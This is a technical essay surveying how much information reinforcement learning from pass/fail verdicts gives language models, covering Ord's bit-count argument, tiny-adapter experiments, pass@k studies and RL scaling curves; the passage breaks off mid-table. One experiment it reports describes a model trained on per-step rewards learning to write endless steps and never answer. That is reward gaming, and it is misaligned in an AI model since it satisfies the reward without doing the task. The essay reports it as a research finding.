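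With more possible answers, seeing the right one provides more information than a verdict on a guess. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, seeing the right one provides 1.49 bits on average, while a verdict on a guess drawn from the same probabilities provides 0.91. With 100,000 equally likely answers, the figures are 16.6 bits and 0.00018 bits, a ratio of about 92,000. In this last case, −log₂ p is also the correct average. Patel's comparison is sound when a model's guesses are spread evenly over many answers, but misleading when one answer is much more likely than the rest.

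Learning theorists have studied the same contrast under the name of bandit feedback, in which the learner finds out only whether its prediction was correct. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that with k possible answers, such a learner makes at most about 8·k·log k times as many errors as one that sees the correct answers, provided at least one of the rules it is considering is always right. If none is, the factor is roughly the square root of k. For finite sets of rules, *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) identifies a regime in which the disadvantage disappears in the long run, apart from logarithmic factors. The disadvantage of learning from verdicts therefore depends on the problem as well as on the number of bits in each verdict.

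Ord's ratio also compares information about two different things, since the 3 bits per token are about which words come next and the verdict is about whether the attempt succeeded. *sft v rl* (2025) measures both in the same way, using a toy model in which the only thing to learn is which attempts count as successes. In that model, seeing one successful attempt provides log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1 per cent that is 6.6 bits, regardless of the attempt's length.

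A verdict at the same pass rate provides 0.081 bits, so a demonstration provides as much information as 82 verdicts. Length cancels out of the comparison because the demonstration and the attempt are equally long. The machine-learning researcher Ahmad Beirami, quoted in *sft v rl*, makes the same point. After allowing for the extra work of generation, a demonstration provides about 110 times as much information per unit of compute, compared with 37 million times by Ord's and Patel's count.

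A real demonstration, unlike one in the toy model, also shows steps that would help with other tasks, so it probably provides more than 6.6 bits, though nobody knows how much more. The toy model also leaves out the work of producing the demonstration. If the company finds one by letting the model try, it needs 100 attempts on average and gets 0.066 bits per attempt, slightly less than the verdicts already provide. If a person writes it, a month-long project costs a month's salary. Existing text seldom records how someone carried out such a project, including their thinking and the mistakes they corrected, and Patel grants that pretraining data lack this. For many long tasks, therefore, a company could not choose pretraining at 3 bits per token instead.

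### Ord's caveats and his prediction about breadth

Ord cautions that the bit counts are upper limits. A model may learn much less than the limit under either method, so the ratio of the two limits does not measure the ratio of what models learn. Bits also differ in value, and Ord gives the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board as an example of information worth very little. He adds that graded rewards could provide more than one bit per episode, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

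He still thinks that a millionfold gap probably matters. For pretraining to be as poor a source of information as million-token episodes, a model would have to learn less than one bit per million tokens of text. GPT-4 would then have learned less than one bit for every 100,000 parameters. The argument still holds with the corrected storage figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, which is 360,000 times higher than that. But it addresses only the amount of information, not how much of it helps with a given task.

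Reinforcement learning greatly improved reasoning models such as o3 at mathematics and programming, even though only a tiny share of the information in o3's weights could have come from verdicts. Ord's explanation is that the shortage of information reduces the breadth of a model's abilities but not their depth. Reinforcement learning can take a system far beyond human ability at one narrow task, as DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari video games showed. But DeepMind found that training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another, and its Go program could not play even a game as simple as noughts and crosses.

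Pretraining, by contrast, improved models broadly. For every subject its developers cared about, a model also learned about thousands of others, including fashion and Ming dynasty politics. A better score on one benchmark was therefore evidence of improvement in areas nobody had tested. Ord predicts that benchmark scores will become weaker evidence of such improvement as reinforcement learning takes up more of training, and that users will discover fewer abilities that the developers did not know about.

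This hypothesis is plausible, but narrow gains alone would not confirm it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* attributes the unevenness to companies' choice of which tasks to reward, arguing that pretraining generalizes no further than RL and only covers more subjects. A useful test would spread the same number of verdicts over more kinds of task. If Ord is right, the model should improve correspondingly less on each kind. If the choice of tasks is the cause, wider coverage should remove much of the unevenness with little loss of improvement on each kind.

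AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess and Go, shows another limitation of bit counts. It learned from the rules alone, with no human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that standard information theory implies it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine the best moves. But a player with limited computing power can still learn a great deal by working out the rules' consequences. The limit of one bit per episode also did not apply to AlphaZero, because it trained its network to match the move probabilities that its search had found, which gave it a detailed correction at every move as well as the result of the game.

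### From few bits to too expensive

None of this yet gives a price. Let B be the number of bits about the task that the model still has to learn, L the length of an episode in tokens, and c the cost of generating a token and training on it. If each episode ends in one verdict, and the model could use every bit,

cost of learning the task = B × L × c / H(p)

Training is too expensive if this cost exceeds V, the lower of the skill's value and the cost of the cheapest other way to teach it. Ord estimates L, and Patel adds H(p). Concluding that training is too expensive also requires B, c and V.

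If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at eight operations per parameter, a million-token episode takes 8×10¹⁷ operations. At the price used above for Cotra's example, 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, c is about $8. Slow generation and the cost of running the agent's tools would make the real figure higher. With c at $8 and a pass rate of 1 per cent, a bit costs about $100. For a month-long project, a bit costs about $10,000.

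Whether $100 a bit is expensive depends on B. If the base model already has most of the necessary skills and needs only 10,000 bits to combine them, the training costs $1 million, which is cheap for a skill that a company can sell to millions of customers. If the model needs 10 billion bits, the training costs $1 trillion. Neither Ord nor Patel estimates B. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that further increases in training will soon become impractical, but he infers this from benchmark results, not from a calculation in bits.

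The formula can also overstate the cost of training in two ways. First, it holds the pass rate fixed, but the pass rate rises as the model learns, and a bit costs a twelfth as much at 50 per cent as at 1 per cent. Second, it assumes that every bit comes from a full-length episode. If the model can learn nine tenths of what it needs from tasks a hundredth as long, at the same pass rate, the total cost falls by about 89 per cent. Few bits per episode therefore imply a prohibitive cost only if B is still large after pretraining and practice on shorter tasks, and if the final verdict is the only source of those B bits.

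## Experiments on how little a model stores when it learns from reward

How much training a task takes depends on B, the number of bits about the task that the model still lacks. Researchers can't measure B directly from a trained network, but they can set an upper limit on it by letting only a small part of the network change and checking how much of the improvement remains. If a model learns just as well when its update can hold only a thousand bits, it needed no more than a thousand bits to learn the task.

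### Rank-1 adapters

The usual tool for this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves all of them fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, one with r columns and the other with r rows:

new weights = W + γ · X · Y

Here γ is a fixed scale, and r is the rank of the update. At rank 1, training adjusts only 8,192 numbers for this matrix.

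Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems with a reward for correct answers. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights. They chose Llama because Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A larger run with a Qwen model on harder problems gave almost identical learning curves at every rank, and the small adapters also learned to backtrack and check their work.

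The researchers expected this result from the bit count. The run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt it could supply at most about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter has 3 million trainable parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, where every token carries information, low-rank adapters learned more slowly than full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

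Thinking Machines apply the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. That run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, the rewards could have provided at most two thirds of a megabyte of information. They predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

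The rank-1 experiment is a loose test of the count, however. At the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines assume, 3 million parameters can store 6 million bits, about 19 times what the verdicts could supply. The parameters would have had enough room even if the model had learned ten times more than the count allows.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further down. An ordinary LoRA adapter can't shrink below rank 1, so they designed a variant called TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, which splits the matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest directions and learns only how to remix them:

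new weights = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the decomposition, and the P's are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole update can shrink to a single parameter.

One experiment compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems. Before this training, the model scored 76 per cent. With 13 trainable parameters, reinforcement learning raised the score to 91 per cent and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95 and 84. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

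Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Anyone with the original model and the random matrices could rebuild the trained model from those 26 bytes. The run used four attempts per problem and went through the dataset three times, which makes 90,000 episodes, and their verdicts could supply at most 90,000 bits. The model stored no more than about a four-hundredth of that. It also could not have memorized the 7,500 training answers, because they would not fit in 208 bits.

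The size of the gain is less certain than the size of the update. In a second set of results, the same untrained model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K rather than 76, and the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 76.0. The 88.2 figure comes from an earlier study, and different prompts or answer checking might explain the gap. If 88.2 is the fairer figure, much of the 15-point gain came from learning to present answers in the expected form, and the supervised model ended up worse than the untrained one.

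The second set of results is more useful because it includes harder tests. For these results, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 of the hardest problems in a collection based on MATH.

| Test | Untrained | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
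| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters gives two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gives 87 per cent. The shortfall is largest on Minerva, a set of university science and maths questions, where training 13 parameters gives about a tenth of the gain.

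The number of parameters needed also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in maths, gained more from full training, with its average score rising from 37.2 to 59.5. Updating 196 parameters produced 29 per cent of that gain, and updating 100,000 produced only 80 per cent. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score. Larger models needed fewer parameters than smaller ones, both in absolute number and as a share of their size.

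Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve these problems and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They also caution that all their results concern maths.

### Other subjects and denser rewards

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, later tested TinyLoRA more broadly, on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary adapter. A student with a tiny adapter then learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on text the student had written, a method called on-policy distillation. Finally, they rounded each of the student's parameters to one of five values, so that each takes about 2.3 bits to store. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers'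 accuracy, and their updates took up about 15,000 times less space on average.

Their purpose was to prove that what a model learns carries over to new tasks. An update of C bits can't memorize much about m training tasks, which gives, with high probability and leaving out some small terms,

accuracy on new tasks ≥ accuracy on training tasks − √(0.35 · C/m)

Morris and colleagues trained 208 bits on 7,500 problems, so the penalty is about 10 percentage points. With a rank-1 adapter that stored 6 million bits, it would exceed 100 points and the guarantee would be meaningless. Zhu, Alur and Kang's penalty was 7 to 8 points in three of the four subjects, each with about 450,000 training tasks, so their updates must have held several thousand bits. This is a rough measurement of B, and it is close to the 10,000 bits at which training would cost about $1 million, according to the calculation for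 million-token episodes with a 1 per cent pass rate.

If small updates suffice because verdicts carry few bits, a reward that carries more bits should need a larger update. Mark Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student project for a reinforcement learning course at Stanford. He trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on MATH problems using one score per attempt, one per reasoning step, or one per token from a larger model. He tried five LoRA ranks from 1 to 256 as well as full training, with three runs of each.

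| Reward | Rank 1 | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| One score per attempt | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| One score per step (best point in the run) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| One score per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The untrained model scored 37.5 per cent. An adapter of rank 1 was enough in every case. With step scores, accuracy later fell to zero at every rank, because the model learned to write more and more steps and never gave an answer. Gernitis concludes that the number of bits in a reward does not determine how large an adapter has to be.

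His experiment was probably too small to show such an effect. Each run had 1,600 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, so the densest reward covered at most 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million parameters and can store about 2 million bits. Even if each token supplied a full bit, which is a generous estimate, the reward would barely have filled the adapter. The test set also had only 100 problems, which leaves about five points of noise in each score.

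Zhu, Alur and Kang's results are better evidence for the same conclusion. On maths problems, their tiny adapters reached about 10 per cent higher training reward when they learned from a teacher's score on every token than when they learned directly from verdicts. The denser signal helped training find a good small update and did not require a larger one. The complexity of the behaviour to be learned therefore sets the lower limit on the size of the update, while the bits in the reward set only an upper limit.

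### Why so few bits can achieve so much

These experiments fit the claim that verdicts supply few bits, but they also make it less alarming. Ord's ratio of up to a million to one compares how much information two kinds of training provide. That difference matters much less if storing 26 bytes is enough to improve a model's maths score by ten points.

Morris and colleagues explain the difference in terms of signal and noise. All the information in a verdict is about the task, but most of the bits in a text are not. A written solution doesn't show which of its features made it correct, so supervised fine-tuning has to treat them all as equally important, and a small adapter uses up its capacity on phrasing.

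Morris and colleagues note a weakness in the comparison behind this explanation. Their supervised models learned from solutions written by someone else, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own. Some of the gap between 83 and 91 per cent may therefore come from the supervised models having to imitate an unfamiliar style.

Fine-tuning a model on its own successes removes that difference. The developer keeps only the attempts that passed and runs ordinary next-token training on them. Every token contributes to the loss, so by a naive count of bits per token this should work far better than policy gradients, but in practice it tends to do worse. One possible interpretation is that the extra bits are noise that drowns out the signal.

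But the model wrote those attempts itself, so their text holds no information about the task beyond the verdicts that selected them. A careful count of the information therefore gives no reason to expect the method to win. The method is mathematically very close to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline. Failures contribute nothing, whereas a policy gradient with a baseline uses them to make bad steps less likely. That alone could account for much of the difference.

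The signal-and-noise explanation also has a limit. Good targeting helps when a model needs only a small change, but it can't make up for a shortage of bits when the model needs a great many, as it would if it had to learn English from verdicts alone. Older systems that learned video games from random weights had to get everything from reward, including how to interpret the screen, and they needed vast amounts of play to learn games that people pick up in minutes.

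### A case that can be worked out exactly

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, proved how this works for a simple task. The model sees a string of d symbols, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. A neural network can easily learn to multiply the symbols one at a time, but learning to compute the product in one step is very hard. In the training data, a fraction p of the examples show the full working and the rest show only the answer.

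During pretraining, the model learns to imitate the mixture. It writes out the working with probability p and is then always right. Otherwise it guesses, and is right half the time. If p is below a third, its most likely response is a guess, so it seems not to have learned the task.

Now keep only the correct responses and train on those. The share with full working becomes

p / (p + (1−p)/2) = 2p / (1+p)

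The odds of a worked response, p/(1−p), exactly double in every round. Once the share of worked responses passes a third, the model's most likely response is the worked one and its accuracy is perfect. Reaching that point takes nine rounds if one example in a thousand shows the working, and 19 if one in a million does.

Reward needs to supply only about log₂(1/p) bits to pick out a behaviour that the model already produces with probability p. But each round must include enough attempts to contain some worked responses, and that number grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is efficient as long as worked examples do not become exponentially rare as the task gets longer.

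Their experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind language models, agree with the theory. With 50 symbols and worked examples a quarter of the time, next-token training alone did no better than chance after more than ten million sequences. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100 per cent with a tiny fraction as many, though it could fail if it began too early in pretraining. Training only on successes was sometimes unstable when the checker tested only the final answer. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of any penalty for failures.

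The experiments also included long multiplication. With five-digit numbers, reinforcement learning took models from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct. With seven-digit numbers and worked examples only a tenth of the time, models did not learn the long method during pretraining in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had no knowledge of the method to strengthen.

### Whether the ability was already there

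Many researchers conclude from results like these that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model can already do. The usual test compares pass@1, the chance of success in one attempt, with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the base model catches up with the trained model when k is large, it could already produce the solutions, and training only made it produce them more often.

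On short problems, an untrained model often catches up with a trained one when given enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after training. Before training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average pass rate of 23.5 per cent. Seeing one success at that pass rate provides only about 2 bits of information.

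Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems before reinforcement learning and 61.4 per cent after it.

They then let the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's first choice for the next token whenever it differed from the untrained model's. This replaced about 4 per cent of the tokens, or about 250 in a typical solution, and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one always did, recovered 35 per cent alone. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger effect, in which fixing the first two tokens brings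 a base model close to its trained counterpart.

However, the other replacements did more than change the style. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking itself, cut accuracy by more than half. Sampling that favoured the untrained model's most probable solutions gave no consistent gain on AIME. So the trained model had learned which choices to make at particular points, and following the untrained model's preferences did not reproduce them. The mixed system also solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model did.

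Pass@256 is also a weak test of ability on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 256 times gives a 23 per cent chance of hitting the right answer. A model that narrows the answer down to a few plausible numbers would do much better without ever finding a valid solution.

For agents, however, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the trained model's lead over the base model grows with more attempts on tasks that require gathering information in several dependent steps. On simpler tasks the two models converge, as they do in maths. Supervised fine-tuning on matched data made the agents worse on the multi-step tasks, so the improvement from reinforcement learning seems to come from the agents' own exploration.

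These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider how rarely a model produces a solution, rather than whether it can produce it at all. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so every solution has some chance of appearing. One that appears once in 50 attempts is easy to reinforce, but one that appears once in a billion is, in practice, absent. On a multi-step task, correct solutions can be rare even when the model often gets each individual step right, because it must get them all right in the same attempt. Training that makes each step more reliable can therefore produce whole solutions that the base model would almost never have found, without teaching any step from scratch.

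### Preparing the model for reward

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning provide no signal. Companies therefore add a stage called mid-training before reinforcement learning. It consists of next-token training on selected material such as maths, code and worked reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the typical amount as 100 to 500 billion tokens.

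Even if a model keeps only a tenth of a bit per token in this stage, 100 billion tokens provide 10 billion bits, about 1,900 times the most that R1-Zero's verdicts could have supplied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also describes the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement learning method greatly improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models. It attributes the difference to the reasoning material in Qwen's mid-training. Thinking Machines did get good results with Llama on easier problems, so reinforcement learning does not always fail on Llama models.

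*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study, shows that reinforcement learning helps most after an intermediate amount of preparation in pretraining. The study used artificial problems whose difficulty depends on the number of operations they require. When problems with 7 to 10 operations made up a fifth of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. When pretraining covered the harder material more thoroughly, reinforcement learning added little because there was less left to gain.

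Preparation can also widen the range of solutions a model tries. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models first trained on several different ways of solving each problem. After reinforcement learning, they solved an average of 48.1 per cent of test problems within 64 attempts across several benchmarks, compared with 44.2 per cent for models without that stage. For agents that use tools, *MidTool* (2026) finds that mid-training speeds up reinforcement learning. Models without mid-training nearly catch up on the training tasks but remain clearly behind on other benchmarks. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes choosing mid-training data so that next-token training teaches the missing skills and reinforcement learning combines them.

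### How far long tasks are from the base model

All the measurements of B come from short tasks. The most agent-like model among them is Zhu, Alur and Kang's database model, which could send up to five queries before answering. Its tiny adapter closely matched the teacher. For a task that takes a person hours, B might be just as small or much larger, depending on what the model still has to learn.

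Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If a single mistake ruins the attempt and mistakes are independent, the model passes about once in 23,000 attempts. If it learns to check its work and reaches 99.9 per cent per step, it passes 37 per cent of the time. This habit may take very few bits to store, especially if the model already checks its work on short tasks. But a model that has never learned to plan a month of work could be missing millions of bits.

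Even in the favourable case, training can take a lot of compute when B is small, because one success in 23,000 attempts gives the model very little to learn from. Tsilivis and colleagues' proof excludes this situation. When success requires every step to go right, it becomes exponentially rarer as the number of steps grows. Something else, such as mid-training or practice on shorter tasks, would have to raise the pass rate first.

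The runs described above give a rough idea of how many episodes the search takes. Morris and colleagues' model used 90,000 episodes to learn a 208-bit update, or more than 400 episodes per bit stored. Fewer might have been enough, since nobody looked for the minimum. At the earlier estimate of $8 for a million-token attempt, the same numbers of episodes on longer tasks would cost the following.

| Number of episodes | Tasks of 1.5 hours (1 million tokens) | Projects of a month (107 million tokens) |
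|---|---|---|
| 90,000, as in the 13-parameter run | $720,000 | $77 million |
| 5.3 million, as in R1-Zero | $43 million | $4.6 billion |

A large AI company could easily afford three of these four, and perhaps the fourth. The table assumes that a long task needs no more episodes than a short one, which is true only if the model starts with a comparable pass rate and has about as much left to learn. Nobody has yet tested the second condition by repeating the TinyLoRA experiment on agent tasks of increasing length. If training a few hundred parameters still produced most of the gain on tasks that take several hours, that would be good evidence that the base model needs to learn only a few thousand bits for long tasks too.

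## Whether reinforcement learning needs ever more compute for each gain

If a model learns as little from verdicts as the bit count implies, training curves should show diminishing returns to compute spent on reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked for this effect in the charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models. He concluded that each further gain takes so much more compute that this kind of scaling will soon be impractical.

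### Two slopes on OpenAI's charts

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024 with two graphs of accuracy on AIME. One plots accuracy against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other against inference compute, which a finished model uses to produce an answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100, and the points on each graph lie close to a straight line. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in training compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

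The training line is about half as steep as the inference line, which is the basis for Ord's rule that 10,000 times more training compute (two successive 100-fold increases) raises accuracy as much as 100 times more inference compute. If the training line rises by exactly 33 points per 100-fold increase, the 10,000 becomes about 4,300. In a later chart, from the launch of o3, accuracy rises from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, which is nearly the same slope as the earlier training line.

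Ord also checked the rule against token counts. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its scores with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3, which fits the rule if, as Ord assumes, GPT-5 had another ten times as much training.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds the comparison interesting but objects that the data have only a handful of points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. Ord's paper reproduces a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which confirm the factor of 100, so the objection about the axis is weaker than it looks. But the slope still comes from one company, one benchmark and an early training method.

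The gain from more training compute may depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), in which the paper's own recipe has more than twice the slope of GRPO. If the slope of Ord's training line doubled, 100 times more training would improve performance as much as 100 times more inference. The paper's experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that OpenAI could have done as well.

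### How 10,000 became a million

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased pretraining compute by a factor of about 100 with each generation. To estimate how much more reinforcement learning compute would give an equal gain, Ord first compared pretraining with inference. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggested that 1,000 times more inference compute matches 100 times more training compute. For the same gain, reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute, so it would have to increase by a factor of 1,000,000.

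The calculation multiplies two uncertain exponents, 1.5 for inference against pretraining and 2 for reinforcement learning against inference. Their product is 3, which gives a factor of 100³, or a million. The factor would be 10,000 if the product were 2, and only 1,000 if it were 1.5. The estimate of a million could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

Poor returns did not matter much at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. In Ord's illustration, raising reinforcement learning from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute increases total training compute by about 9 per cent. But a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its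 pretraining. From that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how much people use the model. By Ord's rule, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning cuts the tokens in each answer by two thirds. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, the increase pays for itself once the company spends about 13 per cent as much on running the model as it spent on training it. If reinforcement learning starts out equal to pretraining, running costs have to be nearly seven times the training cost.

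Ord expected 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which scaling would no longer be cheap. A millionfold increase on Grok 4 would require a million data centres the size of the one that trained it, which had 200,000 processors.

### A constant penalty only shifts the curve

Ord wrote that this poor scaling fits the shortage of information in reinforcement learning. A reader of the essay objected that a shortage of that kind would not change the slope. Suppose a model's score in pretraining rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute C:

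score = a + b · log₁₀ C

If reinforcement learning takes k times as much compute to learn the same amount, then

score = a + b · log₁₀(C/k) = (a − b · log₁₀ k) + b · log₁₀ C

The penalty k appears only in the constant term, so even a k of one million only shifts the line six factors of ten to the right, without changing its slope. Once a company has used enough compute to offset k, each further tenfold increase yields as large a gain as it would in pretraining.

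The line flattens only if the penalty, k, grows during training. If k grows as C^s, the slope becomes (1 − s)·b. Ord's cube corresponds to a slope one third as steep, which would require information per unit of compute to fall as C^(−2/3).

The same reader considered three things that could make the penalty grow. The first is that verdicts give less information as the pass rate approaches 100 per cent, though a developer can bring in harder tasks. The second is that a model may become too specialized in its training problems, so that less of what it learns helps on the benchmark. Better and more varied problems would reduce that effect, and companies have more reason to pay for them as compute becomes the larger expense. The third is longer episodes. Taking all three into account, the reader expected an exponent of 1.5 to 2 instead of 3, and a lower one if episode length stayed fixed.

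### Episodes that lengthen during training

Ord accepted that the information argument was not quite the right shape to explain the slope, and he took up the point about length. DeepSeek's paper on R1 has a chart in which the average response grows in roughly a straight line, from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number n of episodes so far, then

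compute ∝ 1 + 2 + … + n ≈ n²/2, so n ∝ √C

If episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes n, total compute C grows as n². Each episode provides at most one bit, so the information per unit of compute is at most n/C, which falls as 1/√C. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore allows only ten times as many episodes. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of episodes, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half its value at fixed length. More generally, if length grows as n^j, compute grows as n^(j+1) and the slope shrinks by a factor of j + 1.

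This could account for an exponent of 2, but not 3, which would require length to grow as the square of the number of episodes. Even 2 is slightly too high for DeepSeek's run, because responses started at 500 tokens rather than zero. On Ord's figures, they averaged about 925 tokens over the first 800 steps and 4,750 over all 8,000. Ten times as many steps therefore took 51 times as many tokens, not 100, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.7. Ord said he had made some fairly large assumptions and had not checked the calculation on paper.

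The effect also ends when episodes stop growing. If a company trains only on tasks of an hour and a half, the penalty is large but constant, and its curve should be as steep as for short tasks. The penalty keeps rising if the company moves to longer tasks as its model improves. Suppose it goes from 10,000-token maths problems to month-long projects of 107 million tokens, and uses 100 times as many episodes for the projects. The projects then take about a million times as much compute. This happens to match Ord's factor, but here the extra compute produces a model that can do much larger jobs, and not just a higher score on the same test.

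### Larger tasks and dearer tasks

That difference is central to a reply by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Ord thinks most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models reason for longer, which adds a cost every time the model is used. When he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet 3.6, he found only a small gain when both used the same number of tokens. Most of the improvement came from Sonnet 3.7 writing about 30 times as many tokens.

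In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt separates two reasons why models use more compute than before. They may be doing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or their compute may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI labour less competitive with human labour. He expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some limit. Better models have a higher limit. Beyond it, extra compute helps less and less. On some easily checked work, for example, doubling the task length might take eight times the compute.

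Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He has no measurements to prove it, and he drew his graphs from invented data. One could test the claim by checking whether inference costs have doubled faster than the length of the tasks models complete.

The same reasoning applies to training costs. At $50 an hour, a person costs $75 for a task of an hour and a half and $8,000 for a month's project. The earlier estimates for one training episode, about $8 and $860, are each roughly a tenth of the human price. A run of 90,000 episodes therefore costs as much as hiring people for about 9,600 tasks of either length. If longer tasks need no more episodes than short ones, the number of sales needed to repay the training doesn't grow with task length, but if they need many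 more episodes, it does.

Costs also fall over time. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell by less, to about a third of its earlier level in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, although it warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work. A model that needs fewer tokens for the same problem also has shorter training episodes, which counteracts the growth in length that Ord described.

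### Published scaling curves

Several research groups have measured how performance rises with reinforcement learning compute and fitted formulas to the results. Khatri and colleagues trained language models on maths problems in one of the largest published experiments. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also trained language models on maths problems, in 63 smaller runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two common formulas predict the later part of a run. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used small networks that learned two video games from scratch.

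| Study | What the researchers trained | Range | Fitted form |
|---|---|---|---|
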